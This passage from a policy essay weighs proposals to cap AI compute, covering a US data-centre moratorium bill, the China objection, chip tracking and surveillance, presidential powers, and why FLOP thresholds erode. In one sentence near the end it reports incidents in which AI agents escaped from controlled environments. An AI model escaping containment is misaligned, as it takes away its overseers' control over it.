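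Worry about jobs conflicts more directly with the usual proposals for slowing research. People who fear being replaced want companies to sell less AI, but the AI Futures Project's share floors would make companies use at least 70% of their chips to serve customers. That could delay more capable models while existing ones replace workers faster.

The moratorium bill shows the problem with basing a rule on data centres' local effects. The Energy Department would have to publish a quarterly report on each data centre's water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and finances, but not on the number or speed of its chips. Only the electricity figures would be of much use to an inspector enforcing a compute limit. The conditions for ending the freeze have a similar problem. Congress could lift it after settling electricity prices and labour standards, even if AI research was as dangerous as before.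 A dispute over wages could also keep the freeze in place long after researchers had solved the safety problems.

A coalition with mixed motives can still pass a useful rule. Chips that nobody installs can't be used for capability research, whatever the voters' reasons for supporting the rule. Forethought would prefer to begin a slowdown with a hardware freeze. But a supporter who wants lower bills has no reason to stay once the bills come down.

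### Would a limit hand the lead to China?

Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the moratorium bill might as well be called the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act". Two Democratic senators also criticised the idea, which John Fetterman called "China First" and Mark Warner called "idiocy".

The campaign group ControlAI agrees with them about this bill. Leahy and Alfour call a domestic ban on data centres a form of unilateral disarmament. They distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", which include chips and today's models. Armies, scientists and programmers use these technologies, so a country that gives them up while others keep them loses military and economic strength. But superintelligence would endanger whichever country built it, so Leahy and Alfour think a country should ban it even if no other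 country does.

Leahy and Alfour don't object to ControlAI's proposed licences and speed caps for data centres if countries adopt them together. Their approach is weaker before that happens, because a national ban on superintelligence needs a test for superintelligence. The Sanders and Casar bill shows how hard that test is to write. Its list of precursors seems to cover models already in use, and a narrower list might cover nothing until it was too late. A compute limit is much cruder, but inspectors can check some versions of it by counting chips.

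If the United States froze compute alone, it would lose more of its lead the longer the freeze lasted. China appears to have between a tenth and a fifth of America's compute. If American compute stopped growing and China's grew 2.2-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, China would catch up in two to three years. It would probably take longer, because China's chipmakers are well behind and the moratorium bill would ban sales of American chips for Chinese AI data centres. But compute is only part of the lead. In Gan's model, the United States could halt its research alone for up to about 12 months before a follower overtook it. The objection is therefore strong against a unilateral freeze with no end date, which is what the moratorium bill proposes, and much weaker against a short pause or a joint limit. Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek international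 agreements against superintelligence, but their pause wouldn't depend on them.

### Is it a "war on computation"?

Thierer also called the moratorium "an outright declaration of war on computation". The complaint is partly fair because the bill's power test could block a scientific supercomputer that never runs an AI model. It applies less to the pause on large models, since everything below 10^25 operations would stay legal.

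The wider worry is that a limit would mean losing some of AI's benefits. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, said in a statement (ITIF, 2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research and lower costs for families. Sanders also accepts that AI is valuable in science and health care. The disagreement is over whether society needs more capable models soon to get those benefits, or could get most of them by using existing models better. Nobody can measure the value of models that don't exist yet, so supporters of a limit have to argue that the extra time is worth an unknown loss.

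Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute raised a different objection, telling Reason that a national freeze would take away the power of states and towns to decide what gets built within their borders. Loudoun County in Virginia, for example, has used tax revenue from data centres to cut its tax on cars. A cap on how companies train models wouldn't interfere with decisions like that.

### Surveillance and the power to switch off chips

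Any limit on the number or use of chips requires tracking them, and some critics of Plan A called such tracking a global panopticon. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, answered them on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in July 2026. He distinguishes the direct burden of a rule from the harm its enforcement can do. The American ban on cocaine, for instance, led to police raids and street searches that affected people who had never used the drug.

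Alexander thinks chip rules would work more like the rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacists record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. This produces a lot of paperwork and occasional shortages, but most people who don't make or sell the drugs hardly notice. There are fewer chip factories than drug factories, and bigger companies own them. Alexander guesses Plan A would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year. He expects it to raise the chip industry's rank for regulatory annoyance from around the middle of American industries to about the 95th percentile, though a chip expert he consulted put the starting point at the 20th.

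Alexander's reply is convincing for large clusters, which few people own, but less so for a very low limit. Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 unmonitored H100s, for example, might eventually have to extend to ordinary computers. Plan A has a milder version of this problem. If production of phones and laptops roughly doubled, governments might have to ration them or redesign their chips so that they couldn't train AI. Alexander calculates that at current growth rates that doubling would happen in the mid-2030s.

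A rule about how companies use their chips would intrude further than a rate cap, because auditors might read customers' conversations. Alexander points out that OpenAI staff already review some alarming conversations and debate whether to call the police, and that Plan A would bar consumer AI services from keeping users' data. He accepts one clear loss of freedom, a ban on new open-weight models from 2030. Plan A would ban them because anyone can download their parameters, and no government can recall a model once people have copies.

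Concentrated power seems a more serious danger than surveillance. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would let the new department order a company to disconnect or disable a system, and companies could lose their permission to operate, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A president could use these powers to favour friendly companies or punish hostile ones.

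Alexander replies that doing nothing also concentrates power, either in the company that wins the race or in the government that takes it over. Plan A would make companies publish their algorithms and spread compute among more countries. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Alexander admits that a less idealistic government could pass the parts of the plan that concentrate power and drop the parts that spread it. The form of the limit therefore matters a great deal, because officials have much less room for favouritism under a statutory number that applies to every company than under a licence they can refuse or an off-switch they control.

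### What the president could do now

The US president can already restrict computing abroad without asking Congress. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide which chips may leave the country and on what terms. November's rule on rented chips sets a threshold in computing power for some foreign customers, so existing export controls can include a limit of that kind.

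No statute clearly allows a president to tell an American company how fast to run its own chips in the United States. The 2023 executive order that made developers report very large training runs relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president some control over industry for national defence. Using that law to cap or ration computing would be a much bigger step than requiring reports, and companies would almost certainly challenge it in court.

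The government has informal power over particular models. Alexander recounts that officials temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable because they feared people would use it for hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back after the company promised extra safeguards. Companies now tend to hold back such models "voluntarily" until they have satisfied officials, though he describes this arrangement as still in flux. It can delay a release, but it doesn't limit how much computing goes into the next model.

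The Trump administration has shown no interest in a compute limit. Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out compulsory licensing of new models before release, The Standard reports. An order Trump signed in June created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Trump also plans an "AI Force" and an AI czar to lead federal policy. His resistance to stronger oversight puts him at odds with Amodei, Altman and Musk, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports.

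The new Democratic majorities can't change this on their own. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. In March, Reason expected Trump to veto the moratorium if it ever reached him. His term runs until January 2029, so a binding American limit before then would need either his support or the votes of many Republicans to override him. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills after several incidents in which AI agents escaped from controlled environments. A worse incident might persuade more members.

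The European Union also wants to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years, and its proposed sustainability label for data centres sets no maximum for electricity or water, according to Playtech's *UE pune centrele de date sub lupă*. Tripling in that time means growth of only 17% to 25% a year, although newer chips would make computing power grow faster. A cap on the growth of compute might therefore restrain American companies while leaving most of Europe's plan intact, so European governments might find it easier to accept.

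### Why a limit would loosen

A cap written in FLOP weakens as algorithms improve, even if nobody changes it. To hold capability steady while algorithms improve threefold a year, officials would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year, from 10^25 operations to about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, it would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10^22 over the same period.

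Each cut to the threshold would extend the law to more people, so a rule that began by restricting a few giant companies would soon restrict startups and universities too. A hundred H100s, which cost about $4 million, need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations at full speed, but only about six weeks to perform 3.7 × 10^23. The newly restricted groups would have good reason to complain, and politicians could please them by leaving the threshold unchanged. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the secretary who adjusts the threshold would serve a president who might not want the limit, so a formula in the law would be safer than a yearly decision.

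Governments can also drop a limit quickly. The 2023 order contained the first working example of a compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Although it required only reports, Trump revoked it on taking office, less than 15 months after Joe Biden had signed it. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill for models above a compute threshold. The moratorium bill would be harder to undo by neglect, because the freeze would continue until a new law expressly ended it. But Congress could end it with one sentence in the annual defence bill.

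The pressure to loosen or repeal a limit would be constant, and the people it protected might never know it had worked. AI companies and their investors already pay for political campaigns, and they would have reason to spend more because a limit could cost them hundreds of billions of dollars. They would have allies among ordinary savers because, as Reason points out, nearly every American with a retirement account owns a stake in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet.

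Governments would probably find a defence exemption the hardest to refuse. Leahy and Alfour note that AI has already played a critical role in the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a compute limit had the same exclusion, a company could train its largest model under a military contract and later adapt what it learned for other customers. The exemption would also undermine any agreement with China, since neither side would let the other inspect its military data centres, which is where each would most expect the other to cheat.
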